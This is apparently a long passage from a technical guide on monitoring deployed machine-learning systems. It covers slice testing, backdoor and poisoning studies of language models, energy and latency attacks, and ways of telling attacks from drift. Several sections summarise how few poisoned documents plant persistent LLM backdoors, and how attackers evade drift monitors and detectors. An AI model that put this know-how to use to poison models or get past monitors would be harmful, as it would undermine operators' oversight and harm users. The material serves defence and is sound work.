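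Small slices also receive few labels. An operator who labels 200 random messages a day gets two from a slice of 1% and needs six days to collect a dozen. For a customer who receives one message in 10,000, it would take 600 days. Combining categories makes the slices smaller still. Ten languages, ten regions and ten types of account give 1,000 slices, which average 0.1% of the traffic each. If the system records which slice a message belongs to, staff can label extra messages from the rare ones. They still have to decide how small a group and how large a fall in performance to look for. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) recommends setting both limits with experts in the field, because they determine what the test can find.

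Testing more slices produces more false alarms. The rule above, which raises an alarm at three mistakes in a dozen messages, has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each sound slice. An operator who tests 100 sound slices can expect two false alarms per round and has an 86% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy is again to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests, here equally (the Bonferroni correction). To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5%, each of the 100 slices gets 0.05%. With a dozen labeled messages from a slice, the number of mistakes that triggers an alarm rises from three to five. The monitor then catches a fall from 95% to 45% accuracy 89% of the time instead of 99%, and a thirteenth label raises that to 93%. Damage this severe takes almost no extra labels to detect, but milder damage takes many. Detecting a rise in one slice's error rate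 from 5% to 7% takes about 2,700 labels from that slice, compared with 1,175 without the correction.

*meval* (2025), a set of statistical tools for this kind of analysis, uses a slightly more sensitive version called Holm–Bonferroni. For each slice, the operator calculates the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing were wrong, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With 100 slices, the smallest must be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. If the three smallest are 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0011, the first two slices raise an alarm and the third does not, because 0.0011 exceeds 0.05/98, or about 0.0005.

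*meval* also warns against comparing every group with every other, because the strict correction needed for so many tests can hide real differences. Comparing 100 groups this way takes 4,950 tests, while comparing each group with its own reference value takes 100.

These corrections cover only one round of tests, so an operator who tests daily still has the problem of repeated testing. Running a CUSUM on each slice avoids much of it. With 100 equal, non-overlapping slices, each chart advances only once per 100 messages, so together they raise a false alarm about as often as one chart on the whole stream. With the earlier settings, a slice whose accuracy fell to 45% would trigger its chart after about 30 of its own messages, or 3,000 from the stream. A single chart on the whole stream would take roughly 14,000 messages to detect the same drop.

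### Backdoors that deny service

Some backdoors make a model useless whenever an input contains their trigger. In the formula above, the affected group is all such inputs. The target damage may be close to 100 points, but the group's share of the traffic is zero until somebody uses the trigger.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence that an attacker could plant such a backdoor in a language model's original training data and that it would survive later training. Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection, mostly web pages, in a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers poisoned only the pre-training data, in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. After clean post-training, some of the models answered up to 100%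 of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish. The backdoor lasted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the training text. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

All of these models learned from the same amount of text, so the study couldn't show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. This matters because developers train larger models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) answered this question for models of up to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of four sizes, the smallest with 600 million parameters, and increased the amount of text in proportion to model size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

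The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. They treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models continued the same prompts coherently.

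Souly and colleagues examined a related backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's scores were within one point of the clean model's, some higher and some lower. In another experiment, they further trained an existing chat model on 1,000 examples, 100 of which planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The poisoned model answered 75% of one set of science questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model given the same amount of clean training, so a developer choosing between the two on that benchmark would have released the poisoned one. Souly and colleagues suspect it scored higher because its training examples were more varied.

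Routine scores stay normal because the test questions don't contain the trigger, and random guessing is very unlikely to find it. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a million guesses would cover only one in 125 million of them. A larger test set makes the measured accuracy more precise but does little to make the trigger more likely to appear.

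Later training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and that training the model to answer German requests in English almost removed it. But the second method targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer could do only if they knew about the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

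In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that a different backdoor, an integrity attack on models that operate a computer, persisted through a full clean post-training process. With 32 attempts per prompt, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts in a model with 600 million parameters and 93% in one with 4 billion. On general benchmarks after pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

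Monitoring is more likely to catch the attack once someone uses the trigger on a live service, because gibberish is easy to recognise without a correct answer to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if a second language model gave its average token (a word or part of a word) a probability below 1%. An operator could score live replies in the same way. Suppose one reply in 10,000 normally fails this test, perhaps because a user asked for random characters, and the trigger then appears in one request in 1,000. An alarm set at three failures in a batch of 5,000 replies would catch the attack about 91% of the time, with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm in each batch. A service that handles a million requests a day produces 5,000 replies in about seven minutes.

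This works only if the attacker uses the trigger often. If the trigger appears in only one customer's documents, the failures may be too few to notice in the total but obvious in that customer's results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners might place a trigger on their pages to stop language models from using the content, in which case the failures would cluster by page. The test also detects only gibberish, so it would miss a backdoor that makes a model write fluent but extremely long answers.

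The operator may find the trigger by comparing failed requests, and blocking inputs that contain it would restore service quickly. Going back to an earlier version of the model may not help if its developer trained it on the same web pages. Before switching to a replacement, the operator can test it for the backdoor by running the failed requests through it, since they contain the trigger.

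## What reveals an attack that leaves accuracy intact but exhausts the service?

Resource metrics such as response time, energy use, output length and cost can reveal an attack that exhausts the service without reducing accuracy. An image classifier can label every picture correctly and still drain a phone's battery, and a language model can give good answers so slowly that its users leave.

### Why one input costs more than another

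In many systems, the amount of computation depends on an input's content as well as its size. Object detectors, which find objects such as cars and pedestrians in an image, first propose many overlapping boxes that might contain an object. A later step compares the boxes and keeps the best one for each object. If it compares every box with every other, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 19,000 boxes require about 180 million.

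*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes altered images that made a detector propose about 19,000 boxes instead of 101. Processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. It grew by a much smaller factor than the number of comparisons between boxes, presumably because graphics chips make many comparisons at once and the rest of the detector's work stayed the same.

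Some networks save time with early exits, points where they can stop if confidence in the answer is already high. An input that keeps confidence low makes the network run all its layers. In one test, the early layers ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. An attack sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images to the cloud and raised the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. In one study, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

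Gu and colleagues call the common mechanism *intermediate-work amplification*. An input of ordinary size makes some stage of the system process far more boxes, layers or tokens than a comparable normal input would, so filters that count requests or check their size may let it through. They also warn that monitoring only task quality may miss an attack that mainly increases resource use.

Some of these attacks do lower output quality, however. Under the slowest version of the box-flooding attack, the detector kept only 18% of the objects it had originally found. Under a milder version it kept 64%, but processing took only 24.0 milliseconds. The early-exit attack also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99% when the attacker had full access to the model. Operators should therefore keep monitoring performance metrics when they add resource metrics.

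### Models trained to be expensive

An attacker can also tamper with training so that the finished model uses more energy to run. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which are common inside neural networks. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) introduced an attack that trains a network to produce fewer zeros while still giving correct answers. They assumed a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and checks its accuracy on delivery. They altered 5% or 15% of the training updates and measured energy use on a simulated chip. The ranges below cover both percentages and two attack strengths.

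| Network and task | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Increase in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 90.6% to 91.6% | 12% to 23% |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 93.3% | 90.9% to 93.2% | 15% to 35% |
| VGG16, faces | 77.1% | 79.6% to 80.2% | 53% to 57% |

The poisoned face classifiers were more accurate than the clean one, so they would have scored higher on a release check based on accuracy. A check that also measured energy use could have detected them with the same images, without any special ones, because sponge poisoning increases the energy used on every input.

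The chip's design limits the damage. The clean face classifier used 62.7% of the energy it would have used without skipping zeros, so even an attack that removed all the savings could raise energy use by at most 59% (1/0.627 − 1). According to Gu and colleagues, ordinary graphics chips generally don't skip zeros this way, so the attack should have much less effect on them.

An earlier, uncompromised version of the same network would be a better reference for energy use than a maximum the customer sets in advance. Cinà and colleagues point out that the right maximum is hard to know without training the model. Among their clean networks, the share of energy used ranged from 62.7% to 76.7%. An attacker who knew the maximum could also tune the attack to stay below it.

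Measurements on real devices are less clear. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) reports that energy use and response time rose with the share of poisoned training data, but the differences in energy were marginal. Even the clean model's energy use varied slightly each time it was retrained, and the measuring tool recorded some very small amounts as zero. An operator would need measurements from several clean training runs before choosing an alarm threshold.

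Poisoned data can also make language models produce extremely long outputs. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. On certain requests, poisoned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote until they reached their limit of 16,384 tokens. Versions fine-tuned on clean data averaged about 540 tokens on the same requests.

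The poisoned models looked normal on ordinary requests. GPT-4o's answers scored 9.4 out of 10 on one standard test with or without the poison, and they averaged 316 tokens with it and 321 without. As with the triggered gibberish described earlier, the problem would probably appear only once someone sent the live service a request that triggered it.

Even then, average length would not be a very clear sign of an attack. Suppose one request in 1,000 runs to the limit and the rest average 320 tokens. The overall average rises by 16 tokens, or 5%, which a popular new feature could also cause. But if only one answer in 100,000 normally reaches the limit, the attack would raise the expected number of such answers in a batch of 10,000 requests from 0.1 to about ten. An alarm that goes off at three such answers would catch the attack 99.7% of the time and give a false alarm in about one in 6,500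 normal batches of that size.

### Which signals to watch

No single resource metric covers every attack. The table lists seven signals and an important gap in each.

| Signal | What a rise can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tail response time | A small share of very slow requests | Requests that time out, if the monitor counts only completed ones |
| Tokens per request | Longer answers or longer reasoning | Work done by other programs that the model calls |
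| Share of outputs at the length limit | Answers that fail to stop by themselves | Long answers that end just below the limit |
| Energy per request | Extra computation for the same output, as in sponge poisoning | Small increases within the measurement noise |
| Queue length | Work arriving faster than the service can finish it | Waste that spare capacity absorbs |
| Error codes | Timeouts, refused requests and exhausted quotas | Requests that succeed slowly |
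| Cost per user | One account that uses far more than its usual share | An attack spread over many accounts |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, recommend evaluating attacks by their effects on the model, the hardware and the service together. They add that in *agents*, where a language model carries out a task by calling other programs, resource use can build up over many steps while the final output still looks normal.

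The signals show that resource use has risen, but an engineer also needs to know why. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes, including oversized requests, endless loops, bursts of calls to other programs, and requests that deliberately bypass stored answers. If the operator logs each request's input size, number of steps, calls to other programs and use of stored answers, the engineer can identify the cause.

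### Why the 99th percentile reveals what the mean hides

The 99th percentile of response time is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests that normally take one second on average and never more than two. During an attack, 20 of them take 20 seconds each. The mean rises to (980 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 1,000, or 1.38 seconds, which ordinary heavy traffic could also cause. The median hardly changes. But the 99th percentile is the 990th fastest time, and only 980 requests were fast, so it rises from at most two seconds to 20.

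The 99th percentile can miss rarer attacks. If only five requests in 1,000 were slow, the 990th fastest would still be a normal one, and the operator would need the 99.9th percentile to see the problem. The 99th percentile can also fail when slow requests are already common. If 2% of legitimate requests take 20 seconds, it is 20 seconds before any attack, and it stays at 20 seconds if an attack doubles the number of slow requests. Counting the requests that take longer than a fixed time, such as ten seconds, reveals the attack in both cases.

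A jump in 99th-percentile latency may reflect only delays to the attacker's own requests. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a shared server and made 50% to 75% of the requests attacks that produced very long outputs. Other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

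Most users were protected because the server used *continuous batching*, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes, so short requests don't have to wait for long ones. This protection fails when long requests fill the server's memory, because the next request in line may not fit, and everyone behind it has to wait too. Memory use and queue length can therefore warn of wider harm earlier than the attacker's own response times can. An operator can also measure response times separately for established customers, or send test requests at regular intervals.

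### When an expensive request becomes a failed service

The effect of a slow stage on the whole system depends on its share of the total time and on how much time the system has to spare. Suppose a car's camera system takes 20 milliseconds per image and has a deadline of 30. A stage that normally takes two of those 20 milliseconds could take six times as long before the system missed the deadline.

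Gu and colleagues give the general formula. Let T be the normal total time, f the share of it spent in the attacked stage, and A the factor by which that stage slows down. If the stages run one after another, the total time is multiplied by 1 + f(A − 1). The system misses a deadline D when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

One attack on object tracking slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28. By the formula, this is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the total time.

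Deadlines also affect how hard an attack is to detect. Tests of the box-flooding attack used a deadline of 30 milliseconds. Only the slowest version missed it, and it lost so many objects that an operator measuring recall on labelled images would have noticed the attack without timing anything.

A modest increase in computation can cause long waits when many users share a server that is already busy. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average time to serve a request, including the wait, is the normal processing time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. If demand rises by a factor of 2.16, this average grows from 1.25 to 1.76 times the processing time on a server that was 20% busy, and from 1.7 to 7.4 times on one that was 40% busy.

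The factor of 2.16 comes from an attack on image classifiers that run on small devices and send uncertain cases to a shared cloud server. The attacker altered images to make the classifiers less certain and sent no extra requests. With the cloud server near capacity, the 99th percentile for other users rose by a factor of between 2.3 and 12.8, depending on the arrival pattern. Harm can also accumulate over time. In the object-tracking attack, false objects stayed in the tracker's memory from one image to the next, and the average number of objects it tracked rose from 20.5 to 1,678. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the backlog and how long the system takes to recover after an attack stops.

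A timeout limits the delay but results in refused requests or missing results. One attacked system, which passed images through several models, limited how much work could wait. It had to either let its output fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7% of its data. If the slowest requests end in an error and the monitor times only completed requests, 99th-percentile latency may improve during an attack. The operator also needs to track the share of requests that time out.

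The harm depends on what the system does when a result is late. In a driving simulation, the tracking attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car programmed to stop safely would have lost service instead of crashing. A web service might switch to a smaller, less accurate model, in which case an attack on speed would eventually lower accuracy too.

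### Detecting the attack or limiting the work

Detectors that look for hostile requests or outputs have had mixed results. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested filters that checked for unnatural text and used a second language model to judge whether a request was meant to cause excessive reasoning. The filters caught every request from two cruder attacks but only 0.2% of short, fluent requests designed to cause long reasoning. Checking the outputs too raised that to 1.6%.

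Repetition is easier to recognise than excessive reasoning, but a repetition filter still missed many cases in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025). It caught 68% of 50 looping outputs when it looked for repeated sequences of three words or tokens, and 36% when it looked for sequences of seven. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) counts an output as a loop if it ends with the same 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times. An operator could use this rule to stop generation, but a match would not prove an attack, because loops also occur without an attacker. The same paper describes models that got stuck while answering ordinary requests for lists, such as US presidents or EU member states.

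Detection worked much better in a study of agents. An agent may send the whole history of a task to the language model at every step, so the operator pays again for each earlier result. If the first prompt has P tokens and every outside program returns T tokens, N calls to the model process

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens. With a first prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 500, ten calls process 32,500 tokens. If a compromised program returns 5,000 tokens each time, the total is 235,000.

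In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares each prompt with the previous one. In its middle setting, it stops the task if the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. In the example, it would stop the task before the second call. Together with limits on tokens, calls and spending, the monitor stopped all 41 recorded attacks. On its own, it raised false alarms in two of 1,050 ordinary runs (0.2%).

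The researchers later adjusted the monitor to remove those two false alarms, after which it stopped attacks in 2.33 turns on average. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caused no false alarms but took 4.67 turns. The researchers then built attacks that grew too slowly for the monitor to detect. Other limits stopped these attacks, and none cost more than $0.105 against a spending limit of $0.10.

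Comparable detection rates for alarms on tail response time, queue length or energy use are hard to find. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack across a whole system, from first stage to final outcome. Many of the defences reviewed in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* are meant to save money in normal use and have little to do with attackers.

Hard limits don't depend on recognising an attack. *Chatter Attack* (2026) compared limits and detectors on a simulated language-model service, where the attack raised one measure of load from 2.2 to 17.4.

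| Defence | Load during the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Limit on requests per user | 16.4 |
| Blocking the attacker's network address | 7.4 |
| Same, but the attacker changes addresses | 19.3 |
| Loop detection | 9.1 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Limit on output length | 6.2 |

Even the best defences left the load at almost three times its normal level. Limiting requests per user hardly helped, which makes sense if each request uses a lot of computation. A limit on each user's tokens or computing time would target the overload more directly.

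### Where to put a limit

A limit reduces expensive work only if it is applied before that work. Gu and colleagues distinguish *admission caps*, which restrict how much enters a stage, from *emission caps*, which restrict how many results leave it. In one evaluation of four attacks on object detectors, lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 cut the number reported from 152–300 to 6–8. The detector applied this limit after comparing the boxes, so comparing them took just as much work. A monitor that counted reported objects would have shown almost normal numbers while the detector was overloaded.

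Limiting a language model's output length also limits the computation used to generate it, because each token takes a step of computation. The limit does not reduce the computation needed to read a long prompt.

*TrackShield*, a defence for object trackers, caps the number of objects that enter the matching stage. During an attack, this cap cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With two further measures that responded to unusual activity, tracking took 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of images that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. But in another tracker, an unprotected step before the cap took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Limiting stages separately can therefore leave the total processing time unlimited.

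### The cost to legitimate heavy users

An attacker can keep adjusting a request until an attack detector misses it, but can't push a stage past a properly enforced limit. But limits also affect legitimate users with unusually large tasks. An object detector limited to ten objects would ignore real people in a crowded street, and a short output limit would cut off a long report.

In *Persistent Billable State*, a limit on consecutive calls to other programs interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of eight to twelve steps. Applying that limit only when the history was growing abnormally removed these interruptions, but a $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of the tasks. In another test, a fixed $0.10 limit stopped nine of 24 tasks, each after nine of its ten milestones. None stopped early when the system allowed up to $0.16 for tasks that had made verified progress, although the larger budget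 alone may explain the difference.

Limits on a shared service can exclude many legitimate users. One defence against the attack that sent extra images to a cloud server capped the total work accepted from users who had not proved their identity. When the attacker used many false identities, the cap reduced 99th-percentile latency for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server also rejected 52.1% of requests from legitimate users who had not proved their identity, up from 2.8% without the cap. Those users had to rely on the less accurate model on their own devices, and overall accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

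An operator can reject fewer legitimate requests by basing limits on records of legitimate use and giving established customers higher limits. The operator should also record each time a limit takes effect and whom it affects, because response times for the remaining users may look excellent when the server rejects half of the legitimate requests from unidentified users.

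## How can an attack be told apart from ordinary change or a fault?

An attack, a fault and ordinary change can all produce the same drop in accuracy over time, so engineers cannot determine the cause from the drop alone. If a spam filter's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% in a week, spammers may have changed their messages, or a program that prepares incoming mail may have started losing the sender's address. Engineers may also have released a version with a wrong setting, or someone may have poisoned the training data.

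Leest and colleagues describe an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Its monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users, which could have three innocent explanations. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has skewed the traffic, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model needs retraining. If a silent change in data format has corrupted the records, the engineer must repair the pipeline, because retraining would only teach the model the corrupted values. Estimating accuracy without labels doesn't distinguish these causes, because an estimate can show that performance is falling but not why, as Zafar and colleagues point out about one such method.

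### Most alarms are innocent when attacks are rare

Suppose attackers poison a filter in one week out of 500, or about once a decade, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those weeks. Chance, drift or a fault also sets off an alarm in 5% of the other weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, the monitor would raise an alarm for 19 of the 20 attacks, but it would also raise 499 alarms in the 9,980 weeks without an attack. Only 19 of the 518 alarms, or 3.7%, would be due to an attack.

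A better statistical test would do little to change this, because many false alarms come from real drops in performance caused by drift or faults. If chance never caused an alarm, but drift and faults still caused alarms in 2% of weeks, attacks would account for about 9% of alarms. That share depends far more on how often attacks happen. A frequent target such as Gmail might be attacked one week in ten, and attacks would then account for 68% of alarms in the original example.

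An operator can avoid some false alarms from ordinary change by choosing carefully which periods to compare. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure changes with the time of day and the day of the week. A detector that compared one day with the next flagged weekends, while one that compared whole weeks mainly flagged the leak.

### Alarms during a poisoning experiment

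In October 2026, Nwokoye and colleagues reported how often drift alarms coincided with poisoned examples in their tests of intrusion detectors. They used EDDM, which tracks the gaps between a model's mistakes. When they added noise to 40% of the training data for one model, Leveraging Bagging, it set off 24 alarms, only one of which fell on a poisoned example. When they flipped labels instead, no alarm on any model fell on a poisoned example. In five runs with a defence called adversarial training, five of eight alarms fell on poisoned examples, but the researchers listed only runs in which some overlap occurred.

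Requiring an alarm to coincide exactly with a poisoned example is a strict test, because a poisoned example harms later predictions. The same model raised no alarms without poison, and the noise sharply lowered its accuracy, so the attack probably caused many of the 24 alarms.

Other models' alarms had little to do with poison:

| Model | Alarms, no poison | Alarms, 40% of labels flipped | Alarms, noise in 40% of data |
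|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 and 13 (two runs) | 5 | 1 |

The number 13 recurs because every model whose scores match those of always naming the larger class set off exactly 13 alarms, with or without poison. Models whose scores match those of always naming the smaller class each set off exactly 10. A model that always gives the same answer makes its mistakes wherever the other class appears, so these alarms can only reflect the order in which the traffic arrived. The second group was right only 5.8% of the time but set off fewer alarms than the first, because EDDM compares a model with its own earlier performance, and a model that is bad throughout shows no decline.

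Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift alarm does not prove poisoning, and in their data the absence of alarms did not prove safety either.

### Does a sudden drop point to an attack?

Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. This rule of thumb comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

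Innocent causes can be abrupt. The guidance gives the example of a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which would increase every recorded distance by 61% overnight. Software releases also take effect suddenly, like the routine change that made Anthropic's routing fault far more common.

The rule also fails for slow attacks. A filter that loses 0.2 points a week to poisoning looks just like one that is going out of date, and an attacker who has read the guidance has a reason to go that slowly. In the accumulative attack described earlier, performance collapsed suddenly after a quiet period. The last batch was clean, so an engineer who inspected only that batch would have found nothing wrong.

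The speed of a drop is therefore weak evidence. Suppose 80% of detected attacks cause an abrupt drop, and 30% of alarms with innocent causes also involve one. Of the 518 alarms above, about 15 would be abrupt drops caused by attacks and 150 would be abrupt drops caused by something else. An abrupt drop would raise the probability of an attack from 3.7% to 9%, and a gradual one would lower it to about 1%. The alarm would still need investigating in either case.

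### Valid and adversarial drift

Researchers use the term "adversarial drift" for two things. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) uses it for a change that attackers cause by disguising their inputs to get past a trained classifier. Only the malicious inputs change, and how they change depends on the classifier in use. The training data may be clean. Retraining often helps, but if attackers imitate legitimate inputs closely enough, the defender has to find new features that still separate the two.

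Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish *valid* drift, a real change in the source of the data that the model should follow, from *adversarial* drift, a false change that an attacker injects by poisoning the data. The attacker may scatter individual bad examples or supply a coherent group that looks like a new trend. They expect that both can interfere with learning about a real change, but that only a coherent group can cause a false drift signal.

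A system that learns from a stream of data can go wrong by adapting to poisoned data or by failing to adapt to real change. Suppose recent labels suggest that a filter's error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. If the change is real and the operator doesn't retrain, the filter makes 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 messages. Suppose also that if an attacker faked the change, retraining on the false labels would raise the error rate from 5% to 23%, adding 180 mistakes per 1,000. Retraining then gives fewer expected mistakes if the probability of an attack is below 10%.

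If the probability of poisoning is 3.7%, whether to retrain at once depends on how serious each mistake would be. Retraining seems better if the mistakes are equally serious. But suppose poisoning blocks legitimate mail, real drift only lets spam through, and one lost message counts as much as five delivered spam messages. The break-even probability then falls to about 2%, and the operator would do better to keep the current filter. Often the best choice is to keep it for a day or two while staff check the labels, since that delay does little harm.

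Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector meant to avoid both errors. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and rebuilds each example from it. The detector works as follows:

1. Rebuild each new example, including its label, and measure the error. If x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>k</sub> are the original features and label values, and x̃<sub>i</sub> and ỹ<sub>k</sub> are the rebuilt ones, the error is √(Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̃<sub>i</sub>)² + Σ(y<sub>k</sub> − ỹ<sub>k</sub>)²).
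2. Average the errors over a small batch of 25 to 100 examples, and calculate the trend over recent batches.
3. Test whether the trend up to one batch helps to forecast the trend up to the next. If it doesn't, signal drift.

For example, suppose a spam message has two features with values 1 and 0, and labels are coded as (1, 0) for spam and (0, 1) for legitimate. If the network rebuilds the features as 0.9 and 0.2 and the label as (0.8, 0.2), the error is √0.13, or about 0.36. If the same message is labelled legitimate, and the network rebuilds the features as before but the label as (0.7, 0.3), the error is about 1.01.

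A real change and a false label both raise this error, so the detector also needs protection against poisoned examples. When the network learns, it gives less weight to examples that differ sharply from the rest of their class. It also contains a model of noise and switches off inputs that fit that model. Both measures are meant to keep poisoned examples from changing what the network treats as normal.

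The researchers tested the detector on 12 data streams with between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. They either flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random or injected 10 to 100 false trends of 250 examples each. The new detector ranked first of six on every stream against both attacks, even when only 5% to 30% of examples had labels. EDDM had the worst average rank in the fully labelled tests. Reducing the weight of unusual examples helped more against randomly flipped labels, and the noise model helped more against false trends.

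The ranks are more reliable than the robustness scores behind them, because lower scores are better under the published formula, but the results are presented as if higher scores were better. The new detector also had the highest accuracy, which supports the ranking.

None of the attacks targeted the new detector, and the false trends added up to at most 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest stream. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes steadily more common in the data, while poison comes and goes and makes up a small share. An attacker who slowly increased the share of poison would violate that assumption. The tests measured how well a classifier performed when the detector triggered its updates, but not how often the detector correctly identified a change as an attack, so an engineer would still have to establish the cause.

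### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker may also use a few false labels to fake a rise in the error rate and cause a false alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk list several harms from reacting to it, including lower accuracy, wasted computing time and recovery delays. If the operator pays experts to label unusual examples, poisoned examples that look unusual can also use up the labelling budget, even if the experts recognise every fake. Sethi and Kantardzic write that false alarms erode trust in the detector. Enough of them could lead an operator to raise the alarm threshold or ignore a later alarm that is real.

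An attacker can also hide a real change, because many detectors have blind spots. Hinder and colleagues proved that a detector that compares data from two time windows can miss some changes, depending on which windows it uses, however well it measures the difference between them. They tested five kinds of change, designed to escape particular detectors, on five arrangements of windows. Every change escaped at least one arrangement, but at least one other caught it. Running two detectors with different windows therefore makes changes harder to hide, but it also adds false alarms.

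A drift detector can make an attack harder even when the attacker tries to fool the detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers paired with detectors that sent the most unusual files to human analysts. In most tests, the analysts received 500 of the month's 4,100 or 6,200 files, approximately. To pass malware off as harmless software, which is an integrity attack, the attacker had to fool both the classifier and the detector.

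Attacks that nearly always fooled the classifier alone often worked less well against the classifier and a detector together. Making an attack stronger could even reduce its success. Larger changes to a file made it more likely to fool the classifier, but beyond some point they also made the file look more unusual to some detectors. Adding more poisoned training files sometimes reduced the attacker's success for a similar reason.

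On one of the two collections of files, a detector that relied on the internal signals of an ordinary malware classifier was much easier to fool than the same type of detector built on a separately designed network. Operators should therefore avoid building a monitor from the model it checks.

### Finding the cause

After an alarm, the easiest clue to check is the date when performance began to fall. Newly poisoned data can't make a model worse until the model is retrained. If accuracy began to fall between two retrainings, the engineer can therefore rule out recent poisoning and look for drift, a fault, or someone using a trigger planted earlier. This check does not work for models that learn continuously. The engineer can also compare the date with records of software releases, data errors and outside events, as Leest and colleagues recommend.

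The next step is to test the old and new models on both old and new data. The old model is the last version from before the drop, and the old data are a trusted test set from the same period. The new data should be a random sample of recent mail that staff have labelled, because false labels from users could make a sound model look bad. The table uses invented figures to show typical accuracies for each cause.

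| Cause | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, old data | New model, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mail has changed | 95% | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Poisoned data or a faulty training run | 95% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Broken processing of incoming mail | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| A fault elsewhere in the service | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 125 messages per test are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 88%.

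If the old model does badly on new mail but the retrained model does not, retraining is working and should continue. Attackers may still have caused the decline, since disguised spam produces the same pattern as an ordinary change in the mail. Running a filter of a different design on the same messages is one way to check. An ordinary change would probably hurt both filters, while spam tailored to the deployed filter should hurt it more than the other.

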